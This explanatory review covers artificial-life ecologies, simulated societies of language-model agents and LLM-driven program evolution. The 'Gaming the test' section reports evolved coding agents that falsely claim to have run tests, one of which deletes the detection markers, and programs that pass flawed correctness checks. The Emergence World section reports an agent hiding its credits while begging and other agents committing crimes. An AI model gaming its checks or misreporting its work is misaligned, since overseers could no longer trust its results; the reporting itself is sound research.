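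Programs could gain processor time by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The hardest, EQU, marks every position where two strings match. The only logic instruction available was "nand", which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1, and EQU needs at least five nand operations. Performing a function that needs n nand operations multiplied a program's processor time by 2ⁿ, so performing EQU multiplied it by 32 and performing one of the simplest functions doubled it.

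The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward:

| Functions that earned processor time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more variants, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in populations rewarded for all nine functions. No particular simpler function was necessary, but EQU never evolved unless some simpler functions were rewarded. This is a real case of the earlier example, in which a skill needs several changes and selection can preserve them only if each one helps.

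In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, EQU appeared after 111 genetic changes in a line of descent, and 18 of those changes had lowered fitness. The last change before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that change, EQU stopped working. A population can therefore get through a drop in fitness like this one if the next useful mutation comes quickly.

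Avida's programs only had to reproduce, so in that sense they had no set goal, but people chose the nine functions and their rewards. The experiment shows that selection can build a complex ability from useful parts, but not that an ecology will supply a suitable series of rewards by itself.

### An ecology with 60,000 agents

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, removed such rewards and made the world much larger. Their agents live on a grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells and need three resources:

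- **Water** flows downhill and collects in seas and lakes. Agents spend it with every action, and it returns to the landscape.
- **Energy** grows slowly on uneaten biomass. Agents use it up when they act.
- **Biomass** is the material of the agents' bodies. Its total never changes, and a parent has to collect enough extra biomass to make a child.

An agent loses health when it runs out of a resource, and it eventually dies of old age if nothing else kills it first. A dead agent's resources stay in its cell, where others can eat them. In some experiments, agents can attack, which kills every agent in a three-by-three square in front of the attacker.

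A small neural network with 10,000 to 25,000 weights controls each agent. Its inputs always include the agent's condition and the resources in its cell. Depending on the experiment, they also include a compass and a view of the surrounding seven-by-seven block of cells. The network chooses whether to rest, turn, move forward, eat one of the resources, reproduce or, where the rules allow it, attack. It has no memory, and its weights stay fixed for the agent's life. A child receives its single parent's weights, with a small random number added to each.

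In the main experiment, the world was a beach with sea on one side. Agents that wandered onto dry land often died before they found their way back, and their deaths gradually moved biomass out of the sea. In one world of 256 by 256 cells, agents without a compass had moved nearly all the biomass onto land after 125,000 steps. The last agent died around step 185,000, while food was abundant on the beach.

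With a compass, some agents evolved a way to use this food. They walked inland, ate and returned to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and count it as present when the uneaten biomass on land falls at least 10 per cent below its peak. They ran each setting four times for up to two million steps:

| World size in cells | Agents at start | Mining evolved (compass) | Died out (compass) | Died out (no compass) |
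|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

When agents had no compass, mining evolved in only one of the 20 runs, in a world of the largest size. A further 192 runs confirmed that mining evolved more readily in larger worlds. Per step, populations in worlds of 512 by 512 cells discovered mining about six times as often as those in worlds of 128 by 128, and died out at a twenty-fifth of the rate.

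Many small worlds do not replace one large world in an experiment. The researchers compared 4 large, 16 medium and 64 small worlds, with the same total area and the same total number of agents at the start for each size. Mining evolved in all of the large worlds and 15 of the medium ones, but it was unreliable in the small ones, where many populations died out. Part of this difference is to be expected, since miners in a large world can spread into areas where nobody has discovered mining, whereas the agents in each small world have to discover it for themselves.

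In an all-water world of 512 by 512 cells where agents could attack, populations with vision averaged 16,300 agents, compared with 7,300 without it. Agents with vision moved less, ate more and attacked a third as often. They killed 0.75 agents per attack, compared with 0.38 for blind agents. But kills per attack is a poor measure of skill, because blind agents often crowded into corners, where one attack could hit several neighbours. In worlds of 128 by 128 cells, blind agents killed more per attack than those with vision.

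Bejjani and colleagues also varied the settings, mostly in worlds of 256 by 256 cells. The starting number of agents hardly mattered, since populations that began with 128 or 8,192 soon approached a similar size, set by the available food. More food made mining more likely. Mining evolved reliably over a roughly thirteen-fold range of mutation sizes, but populations died out when mutations were much smaller or larger. A field of view of three by three cells was little better than blindness, and nine by nine was no better than seven by seven. When attacks did half the damage, agents attacked less and populations grew.

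### More agents, but slower history

The largest beach world ran at 55 steps per second on one Nvidia H100, so two million steps took about ten hours. A step has no fixed duration, but if each one stands for one second, the run covers 23 days of simulated time at S = 55.

Smaller worlds ran faster. The next table shows the step rates in the all-water world and the average number of agents with vision. The last column is their product, the total number of actions per second.

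| World size in cells | Average population | Steps per second | Agent actions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 1,092 | 415 | 450,000 |
| 256 × 256 | 4,213 | 235 | 990,000 |
| 512 × 512 | 16,345 | 142 | 2,320,000 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 63,198 | 40 | 2,530,000 |

The largest world held 58 times as many agents as the smallest in the table, but ran at a tenth of the speed. The last increase in size nearly quadrupled the population but raised the total number of actions by only 9 per cent. The researchers stopped the largest runs after 1.7 million steps because their GPU time was limited.

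Agents in a larger world can still make a discovery sooner if they need fewer steps. On the beach, enlarging the world from 128 by 128 to 512 by 512 cells made them six times as likely to discover mining per step, but slowed the simulation from 535 to 190 steps per second. They were therefore about twice as likely to discover mining per hour of computing. The next increase in size brought no such gain. Mining began after an average of about 57,000 steps in both the 512 by 512 world and the next larger one, which took 5 minutes in the first and 17 in the second. This comparison is rough because each size had only four runs.

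The Kempner Institute says the team is now working on worlds that run across several GPUs. This should allow more agents, but it is unlikely to increase the number of steps per second because of communication delays between the chips.

### Other recent simulators

The simulator behind these experiments has more features than they used. In *DIRT*, Wang, Van Amburg and colleagues describe weather, seasons, smell and sound, as well as inherited traits such as speed and toughness. They also compare how many agents other simulators can hold in one world. Only MAgent, with an advertised capacity of a million, exceeds DIRT's 100,000, but its users rarely run so many, and its agents cannot have offspring.

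*JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) has far fewer agents but gives them more abilities. The researchers ran up to 256 agents for 65,536 steps on one Nvidia A100, but did not report a step rate. The agents have memory, can change how fertile the land is, and can send messages that reprogram simple robots. The researchers proved that suitably arranged robots could carry out any computation in an unlimited world. However, they designed that arrangement by hand, so the proof does not show that such an arrangement evolved in the simulation.

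The agents evolved much simpler behaviour. In a run with 128 agents, the population formed diagonal strips of fertile land and travelled along them, and robots on the same strips helped to produce food. Lu and colleagues describe this as rudimentary agriculture and tool use. The strips later collapsed. The evidence for communication is weaker. The agents' actions became more sensitive to messages, but this doesn't show that the messages carried useful information. With 256 agents, this sensitivity stayed near zero.

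*Microcosmos* (Tensen, Regan and colleagues, July 2026) has more realistic physics. Its creatures are elastic threads that swim in a two-dimensional fluid. The team ran up to 500,000 particles for 1,000 steps on one GPU, and computing time grew only in proportion to the number of particles. So far, evolution has selected swimmers by distance covered and food collected, or searched for a variety of swimming styles. The simulator is not yet an ecology, but the team plans to add birth, death and competition between creatures in later versions.

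### How to measure open-ended evolution

All these projects aim for open-ended evolution, in which new forms keep appearing. Researchers still disagree about how to define it, and some measures make sense only in Avida, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) points out. Most definitions require a continuing supply of new adaptations, and some also require that the most complex organisms become more complex over time.

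Counting new genes is not enough, because random mutation produces them endlessly. Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues therefore measured how long genes last. A gene's activity is the time it has existed in the population. For D different genes with an average activity of ā,

total activity = D × ā

A second measure, new activity, covers only genes that have recently lasted long enough to count as useful. It is the sum of their activities divided by D. To set that threshold, the researchers run a "shadow" population alongside the real one. It has the same births and deaths, but which individuals reproduce or die is chosen at random, so genes survive only by luck. Evolution counts as unbounded if new activity continues and total activity keeps growing.

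The fossil record of life on Earth passes this test. Channon (2001), in *Passing the ALife test*, reported that the first artificial system to pass was Geb, a two-dimensional world of fighting and reproducing agents. One weakness of the test is that the real and shadow populations drift apart by chance. Channon's improved version avoids this by regularly resetting the shadow to match the real population, and Geb passed that version too. Its agents evolved to follow, fight, flee from and mimic one another, so a system can pass the test with quite simple behaviour.

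Other researchers measure complexity directly. *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) describes a platform unrelated to the physics simulator of that name. The platform has no single fitness score, but it still compares agents on qualities such as energy efficiency. Sharma counts evolution as sustained if at least a tenth of genetic changes last more than 500 generations, and estimates complexity from how poorly a description of the agents compresses. A repetitive description compresses well and so counts as simple.

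In 7 of 12 runs of 10,000 generations, evolution stayed active by this standard. But in all seven, complexity levelled off at a score of 140 to 155. New variants continued to replace old ones without becoming more complex.

### Why runs level off

A world may not reward new abilities. In Avida, a program that performs all nine functions gets no further reward for performing a tenth. The agents with vision did not benefit from a wider view, perhaps because without memory they could not plan around distant objects. But a richer world is not enough on its own. In JaxLife, the agents used robots to grow food, although the robots could in principle do any calculation.

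Agents might enrich the world themselves, as beavers do by building dams. Sharma tested this by letting agents release a lasting chemical. In ten runs the chemical worked, and in ten others the agents incurred the penalty for releasing it but no chemical appeared. After 50,000 generations, complexity was zero in both groups, far below the earlier plateau, so these agents had little to build on. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what more capable agents could do with the same ability.

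Some simulated populations that seem to have stopped evolving are still changing slowly. Olson, in *Evolution isn't over until you click stop*, describes simulated prey under attack by predators that struck at random. After 1,200 generations the prey showed no sign of swarming, and Olson was ready to conclude that such attacks did not favour it. At 2,000 generations a small change was statistically significant, and by about 20,000 the swarms were obvious. If a generation in the largest beach world lasted 1,000 steps, 20,000 generations would take more than four days to run. More time does not always help, though. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU had as much time as the others and tested more variants, yet none evolved it.

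Population size has better support as an explanation, at least for simple abilities. Larger worlds made mining more reliable and extinction rarer, and *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites evidence that computing power partly limits what artificial life produces. That evidence comes from Geb. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon (2019) separately varied the size of the world, from 10 by 10 to 80 by 80 cells, and the maximum number of neurons per agent, from 20 to 160. He measured an agent's complexity by the number of different genes that helped to build its neural network.

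Complexity levelled off when Channon raised the limit on either population size or brain size alone. When he raised both limits, it continued to grow throughout the range he tested.

Complexity grew slowly, however, rising with the logarithm of the maximum population or the maximum number of neurons, whichever was smaller. Each doubling of both limits added about the same number of genes, so ten such additions would require limits 1,024 times as high. The largest experiments already took years of computing. At that rate, more hardware alone would bring steadily smaller returns, although complexity might grow differently in another world or by another measure.

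How a system represents its organisms also matters. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews a family of very simple models in which a mathematical function scores patterns of any size. Larger patterns allow more combinations, so a higher score is always possible. In one version on a grid, the program did not treat patterns as distinct individuals, and nothing meaningful evolved. A later version treated each connected group of cells as one individual that could copy itself, and its patterns grew without an evident limit.

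Patterns grew larger when they competed only with nearby patterns, and sometimes giving two competitors a joint score produced more variety. But growth in these models means that patterns contain more cells, and a pattern can be large and score highly without sensing anything or solving a problem. The models therefore show that a suitable encoding can remove one obstacle to growth, but they do not show that it leads to intelligence.

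Encoding and population size can also make up for each other. In beach worlds of 256 by 256 cells, every population with very small networks died out, as did half of those with the largest networks. In worlds of 512 by 512, both kinds consistently evolved mining. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that small networks allow few good solutions, large ones take longer to search, and a larger population helps with both problems.

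Sharma is now testing a more flexible encoding that also protects new forms from immediate competition. In the first results, the groups differed more than before, but these results come from two runs of only 500 generations. No experiment has yet combined a rich world, long runs, a large population and a flexible encoding, so nobody knows whether removing all four limits would be enough.

### How capable the agents are

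The evolved agents are much less capable than the best agents that learn from rewards. EQU took thousands of generations to evolve, though the researchers wrote a program for it by hand using only 19 Avida instructions. An ordinary processor can do the same calculation in one or two instructions.

The miners on the beach can find food inland and return to water, but a few lines of code could produce similar behaviour by making an agent walk away from the sea until its water runs low and then turn back. The miners cannot remember places or learn during their lives. JaxLife's agents have some memory, but the evidence so far shows only simple patterns of farming and movement. None of these ecologies has produced agents that reason, use language or design tools.

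Aaron Walsman, who led the beach study, told the Kempner Institute that the work is not meant to offer a new way to build AI systems in the near term. He hopes that larger worlds will produce abilities like those of octopuses or birds, but does not know whether size or better design matters more. These populations start with random networks or programs that can only copy themselves, and they spend much of a run evolving behaviour as basic as finding food.

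## Populations of language-model agents

Large language models are neural networks trained to continue human text. Agents built on them can talk, plan and write programs from the first step of a simulation, unlike the agents in the ecologies above. But they are far slower than the small networks on the beach, because they usually write out a plan before they act.

### How fast one agent can write

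A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the tokens of a reply have to come one after another, like the steps of a physics simulation. Suppose an agent writes n tokens for each decision at v tokens per second, and spends another ℓ seconds on everything else, such as reading its instructions or waiting for other agents. If each decision covers D simulated seconds, then

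S = D / (n/v + ℓ)

If ℓ is negligible, an agent that writes 200 tokens per simulated minute at 100 tokens per second takes two seconds to simulate each minute, so S is 30 and a simulated life of 20 years takes eight months. At an S of one million, the agent would have to write those 200 tokens in 60 microseconds, which is about 3.3 million tokens per second in a single stream, or one every 300 nanoseconds.

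The fastest systems of 2026 are well short of this. Willison (2026) reports 17,000 tokens per second for a small model on a chip from the start-up Taalas, and more than 1,200 for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of chips built to generate text quickly, and Nvidia showed 10,996 in its own demonstration. Miller (2026), in *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark*, reports 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware for Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights.

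| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | S at 200 tokens per simulated minute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Taalas | 17,000 | 5,100 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Groq 3 LPX, Nvidia's demonstration | 10,996 | 3,300 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Groq 3 LPX, Artificial Analysis | 3,431 | 1,030 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,200 | 360 |
| Kimi K2.6, Cerebras | 981 | 290 |

The fastest of these would have to generate text about 200 times faster to reach an S of one million, and the trillion-weight model about 3,400 times faster. Taalas gets its speed by building the model's weights into the chip's circuits, so a population on such chips could evolve its instructions and memories, but hardly its weights.

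The Groq hardware shows why the remaining gap is hard to close. Its chips keep all weights in fast on-chip memory, but each holds only about 500 megabytes, so a model with 31 billion weights needs around 62 chips. A message from one chip to the next takes 350 nanoseconds, longer than the 300 nanoseconds available for a whole token. Speculative decoding, which NVIDIA lists among the uses of this hardware, avoids some of the waiting. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, but this saves time only where the draft is right.

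### Many agents on the same processors

Artificial Analysis sent the Groq rack one request at a time, which gives the highest speed for a single agent. When many agents share the hardware, each has to wait for the others. *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured this in AgentSociety, a simulated city whose inhabitants commute, work, shop and message one another. A language model with seven billion weights, running on 24 GPUs, controlled all of the inhabitants.

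Each round of AgentSociety covers 300 simulated seconds, and the city's clock advances only after every agent has finished. With 1,000 agents, a round took 13.2 seconds, so S was about 23. With 30,000 agents, it took 252 seconds, and S fell to 1.2. Although the larger population had 30 times as many agents, their combined simulated time per real second was only about 1.6 times as high. An average call to the language model took 4.6 seconds with 1,000 agents and 123 seconds with 30,000.

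More GPUs would help at first. In a test with 3,000 agents, speed rose in proportion to the number of GPUs as long as the model answered every request. But an agent in AgentSociety generates about 62 tokens per round, which takes 0.62 seconds at 100 tokens per second. Even with a GPU for every agent, S could not exceed about 480 at that generation speed.

Designers can also call the model less often. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes OASIS, a simulated social network that supports up to a million agents. Many of its agents are inactive at any moment, and some actions do not involve the language model.

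### Simulated years in a few days

The easiest way to raise S is to let each decision cover more simulated time. If an agent still writes 200 tokens per decision at 100 tokens per second, the results are as follows:

| Simulated time per decision | S | Decisions in a 20-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 | 10.5 million |
| 6 hours | 10,800 | 29,200 |
| 1 day | 43,200 | 7,300 |
| 23 days | about 1,000,000 | about 320 |

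A designer can therefore get a million-fold speed-up on ordinary hardware if each agent makes a decision only about once every three simulated weeks.

*Agentopia* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest simulated span so far, with 100 agents living for ten simulated years. The agents pursue goals, make friends and keep diaries. According to a summary by the training platform DAIR.AI, one run used 13.7 billion tokens in 567,000 calls to a language model. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens, the run would cost about $6,900. Each agent gets about 1.6 calls per simulated day, including its share of any calls that run the world. If each call takes 30 seconds and the agents run in parallel, each making one call at a time, the ten years pass in about two days, for an S of about 1,900.

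An agent that wrote 200 tokens every simulated minute would write about a billion tokens in ten years. Agentopia uses 137 million per agent, including everything the model reads. It uses fewer because each agent follows a weekly plan with only one slot per day for activities of its own. This means an agent can't, for example, burn its dinner and then decide to cook another one that day.

Luo (2026), in *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, tested the effects of a finer calendar by dividing each day into four six-hour blocks. Luo ran five agents on one laptop graphics card, using a small language model that answered one request at a time. A simulated year took 33 to 40 hours, so S was between about 220 and 265.

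In a ten-week comparison, the four-block calendar produced 2.72 times as many activity records per agent as the original calendar, which had one slot per day. With the original calendar, 58 per cent of the records of solo activities exactly repeated earlier text, compared with 10 per cent with four blocks. Luo ran each version only once, so chance may explain part of the difference, but the four-block calendar clearly required more model calls.

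Long runs also fill the agents' memories. Luo's system condensed older events into short summaries, but one of the three year-long runs still stopped in week 51, when the text given to the model exceeded its length limit. About 10 per cent of all activity records lacked at least one answer.

A game world can appear sped up simply because its days are short. In *Project Sid* (2024), language-model agents lived in the video game Minecraft for 12 game days, which took a little over four hours. This gives an S of about 72, but a Minecraft day lasts 20 minutes for human players too, and the agents walked and talked at the game's ordinary speed.

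### A society in real time

Emergence World, which the company Emergence AI built to watch agents over long periods, runs in real time. Its worlds follow New York time, and the agents can look up current weather and news, which a faster simulation could not supply in advance. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five worlds of ten agents each, which ran for 15 days. Four worlds each used a different language model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

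| Society | Agents | Simulated span | Real time | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSociety, small city | 1,000 | 5 minutes | 13.2 seconds | 23 |
| AgentSociety, large city | 30,000 | 5 minutes | 252 seconds | 1.2 |
| Project Sid | 50 | 12 game days | about 4 hours | 72 |
| Agentopia on a laptop card | 5 | 52 weeks | 33–40 hours | 220–265 |
| Emergence World | 10 per world | 15 days | 15 days | 1 |

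Agents in Emergence World had to earn energy and died if they ran out. Emergence AI's own account, *Emergence World*, reports that the agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183 crimes, such as theft and arson, and were all dead after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes but neglected to earn energy and died within a week. All ten Gemini 3 Flash agents and all ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents survived, but the Gemini agents committed 683 crimes while the Claude agents committed none. However, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent begged for credits while hiding its own.

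*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), published in Fortune, presented the result as a contest that Claude had won. Akkil and colleagues caution against ranking the models. The figures come from one representative run per world, and the company chose cheaper versions of the models.

As in the ecologies, an agent's behaviour depended on its neighbours. Agents running on Grok broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions when all their neighbours also ran on Grok, but in 0.4 per cent in the mixed world. A model that survives well in one population might therefore do badly in another.

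Despite the deaths, the populations did not evolve, because the survivors had no offspring to inherit their traits. The agents could create a new member only by vote, and they did not create one in any world.

Agentopia comes closer to evolution. Wang, Zheng and colleagues scored the agents' lives for well-being, selected high-scoring examples of behaviour and trained the language model to imitate them. The model then scored 15.6 per cent higher on a separate role-playing test. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) notes that the agents get their social feedback from other AI models. Selection may therefore partly favour behaviour that gets good feedback from language models, though the gain on the separate test suggests that this was not its only effect.

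### Language models as a source of mutations

A language model can also propose the variations in an evolutionary process. As Yampolskiy observed, random changes usually break a program, but a model trained on large amounts of code proposes changes that often work and have a purpose. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Evolution through Large Models, by Lehman and colleagues, as an early system of this kind. That system evolved short programs that built walking robots in a two-dimensional world.

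The best-known successor is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to calculations on encrypted data, describes how it works:

1. **Set-up.** A person describes the problem, supplies a simple first program and writes an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidate solutions.
2. **Parents.** AlphaEvolve draws earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
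3. **Rewriting.** A language model reads the prompt and proposes changes to the code.
4. **Test.** The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
5. **Selection.** Correct programs with high scores join the database and can become parents.

If the database kept only the highest-scoring programs, it would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve can divide its programs among "islands" that evolve separately. It can also sort them by traits such as length and keep the best of each type, a method called MAP-Elites. A long program with a promising idea can then survive even if a short one scores higher.

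In DeepMind's first report on the system, Novikov and colleagues (2025) describe a method for multiplying two four-by-four complex matrices using 48 multiplications. The previous best, which follows from a 1969 method, needed 49. As a control, they switched off evolution, so the language model always started from the original program. This version did worse on both problems in the comparison, so the model's gains came partly from building on its own earlier results.

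Later systems need fewer attempts. ShinkaEvolve, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in September 2025, worked on fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. It tested only 150 programs and slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's result of about 2.635. It saves tests by rejecting proposals that closely resemble earlier ones, and it sends more requests to whichever of its language models has recently produced the most improvement.

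Neither system is clearly the best in general. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a free alternative that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. With equal budgets, it did better than both ShinkaEvolve and another free system, OpenEvolve, on six of the nine.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that solve a given problem, but the same method can also improve the program that makes the improvements. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical version, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for most practical programs, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) instead tests whether a change helps.

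The individuals in this population are coding agents. Each consists of a language model and the ordinary program around it, which contains the model's instructions and its tools for reading and editing files. Evolution changes only this program, while the model's weights stay the same.

All working agents remain in an archive. In each round, the system picks a parent, shows it records of tasks it failed and asks it to modify its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive with its score. Otherwise, the system discards it.

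The choice of parent balances success against novelty. For an agent that solves a share a of its tasks and already has c working offspring, the probability is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c)

An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. One that solves only 30 per cent but has no offspring gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the system picks it more than twice as often.

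The main experiment used SWE-bench, a test in which an agent has to repair real faults in published software. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a test with several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or an average of 4.2 hours and $275 per new agent.

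Two controls tested the contributions of the archive and self-modification separately. In the first, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest agent. It finished only slightly above the starting score, because one bad change harmed every later version. In the second, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements in coding could not lead to better modifications. The score levelled off at just under 40 per cent. The archive therefore mattered more than self-modification, although both helped. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, as in the Avida population that evolved EQU.

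An agent that scores well at repairing software may be bad at redesigning itself, so a high score does not guarantee good offspring. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor, therefore guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs.

People still designed the outer loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine, including the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the agents could not change it. Newer systems leave more of the outer loop to the agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* highlights Hyperagents (2026), in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified, and credits it with improvements across different kinds of task.

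### The time it takes to test a program

Once a language model can write a good proposal in seconds, testing takes up most of the time. At 100 tokens per second, a 2,000-token proposal takes 20 seconds to write. If the test takes an hour, even instant writing would shorten each generation by only about half a per cent.

Novikov and colleagues consider it reasonable to spend around 100 hours of computing on testing a single candidate, though a test that splits into separate parts can run on many machines at once. Faster language models help more with the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose tests consist mainly of language models writing code.

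Researchers can save time by testing in stages. The Darwin Gödel Machine first tests each new agent on ten tasks and moves on to larger sets only if the agent does well enough. This works because a bad coding agent usually fails early.

Designing the test also takes human time. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, specialists spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often noticed a missing requirement only when a program violated it. Faster computing does not shorten this work much, because people have to look at the results and decide what they want.

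### Gaming the test

Evolution raises the score even when the score doesn't measure what the experimenter wanted. In an early example, Sims's tall creatures fell over instead of walking. Programs written by language models can exploit less obvious loopholes.

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes claimed to have run software tests when they had not, and the researchers used the system to reduce this habit. To detect false claims, the scoring program looked for markers that the agent's code added to the record of its work. One evolved agent still made false claims but got a perfect score because it had removed the code that produced the markers.

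In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves programs for graphics processors, had made some calculations 10 to 100 times faster. Users soon found that some of the programs were not doing the calculations properly. A flaw in how the test handled memory had let them pass the correctness check. The company withdrew its claims and revised the test.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to a wide range of mathematical problems, warns that solutions to these problems can also exploit an imprecise evaluator. For instance, if a function has to be positive everywhere, a program can check it only at a limited number of points, and an evolved function may dip below zero between them. An exact proof or a finer check exposes the error, provided someone thinks to do one.

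Faster search makes loopholes more of a problem. Suppose one proposal in a thousand exploits a flaw in the test that gives a perfect score. A run of 80 proposals has about an 8 per cent chance of including at least one, but a run of 10,000 is almost certain to. Selection then favours that program and its descendants over programs that do the task as intended. An experimenter who speeds up the search a hundredfold therefore needs a better test, or a second test that is kept out of the search.

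### Opponents instead of a fixed test

Competitors can replace a fixed test, as in the AlphaStar league. Digital Red Queen, a January 2026 project by Sakana AI and researchers at MIT, uses the programming game Core War, which also inspired Tierra. In the game, two or more short programs share a computer's memory, and each is written to crash the others. In every round, a language model evolves a new program that has to beat all the previous winners.

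The early winners were specialists, but later ones were better at beating human-written programs that were not used during evolution. Winners from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained different. This convergent evolution suggests that a few general strategies work well in Core War. A match takes very little computing, so the method suits this game much better than tasks where each test lasts for hours.

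Competition makes it harder to succeed with one fixed trick, because later opponents can adapt to it. But all the programs play the same game, and a fault in its rules could benefit them all. A strong Core War program also has no ability outside Core War.

### What the language model brings with it

All these searches begin with a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing. If each of ShinkaEvolve's 150 tests only determined whether to keep a program, selection supplied at most 150 bits of information, or about 19 bytes, and even a short circle-packing program is many times longer. The scores and comments in the prompts added some more, but the language model supplied most of the code, including optimisation methods that people had invented long before.

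The Darwin Gödel Machine likewise started with a model that could already repair a fifth of the faults in the test. It found better ways to use that model without changing the model's weights. Evolution strategies can adjust the weights, but they too have worked best on models that were already trained.

This head start explains how 80 or 150 attempts can achieve something useful when Avida needed millions of variants to evolve a single logic function. The short duration of these runs is also not comparable to the billions of years that natural evolution took, because natural evolution first had to produce the people who wrote the training text.

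## Whether behaviour developed in simulation works in the physical world

Some of the programs in the searches above earned high scores through faults in their tests. A simulated robot's test includes the simulator's physics. No simulator reproduces real physics exactly, so selection can favour robots that move in ways no real machine could.

Behaviour that works in a simulator often works less well on a physical robot, and roboticists call this loss the reality gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, use that name for the differences between the two worlds and call the loss itself the performance gap. If a policy earns an average total reward of J_sim in simulation and J_real on the robot, the loss is

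|J_sim − J_real|

It can be small even in an inaccurate simulator, provided that the policy tolerates the differences.

Those differences have many causes. Simulators usually treat a robot's limbs as rigid and its motors as responding instantly. Real limbs bend and vibrate, and real motors lag behind their commands and weaken when the battery's voltage drops. Parts also heat up and wear out. Contact is especially hard to model, and even the best simulator in Zhang and colleagues' ball-and-cubes test did not fully match the real results.

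### Why search widens the gap

In *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013), Mouret, Koos and Doncieux tested gaits evolved in simulation on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers determined each gait, and a gait's fitness was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. Over ten evolutionary runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation but only 411 on the physical robot.

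Because only two numbers varied, the researchers could map nearly every possible gait, using 5,500 tests in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulator's map had four peaks of high fitness, while the robot's had only one large peak. Many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and on the robot, but the simulated score did not favour them over gaits that worked only in simulation. Those that worked only in simulation often depended on slipping feet or on fast, unstable movements, which the simulator modelled poorly.

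A simulated score is the robot's true score plus an error, so choosing the highest score favours both good robots and errors that overstate performance. Suppose candidates' true distances have a standard deviation of 100 millimetres, and the simulator's errors are independent of them with the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, the simulator overstates the distance of the top-scoring candidate by an average of 109 millimetres when there are ten candidates, 229 when there are a thousand and 344 when there are a million. The winner's true distance rises by the same amount on average as the search grows, so in this case a larger search still produces a better robot.

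Outright bugs are rare, but they are more harmful because they produce huge errors. A candidate that gains ten metres from a bug will win however badly it walks. A faster search is more likely to find such a bug, just as it is more likely to find a loophole in the tests of evolved programs.

### Creatures that exploited faulty physics

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected researchers' own accounts of such cases:

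| Task | What evolved | Flaw in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Swim fast (Sims's creatures) | Bodies that rapidly twitched small parts | Errors in calculating fast movements added up and pushed the creature forwards |
| Jump (Sims's creatures) | Bodies that knocked two of their own corners together | The collision code threw them into the air |
| Cross the ground (soft robots) | Tiny bodies that vibrated | Parts sank into the ground between two steps, and the program pushed them out |
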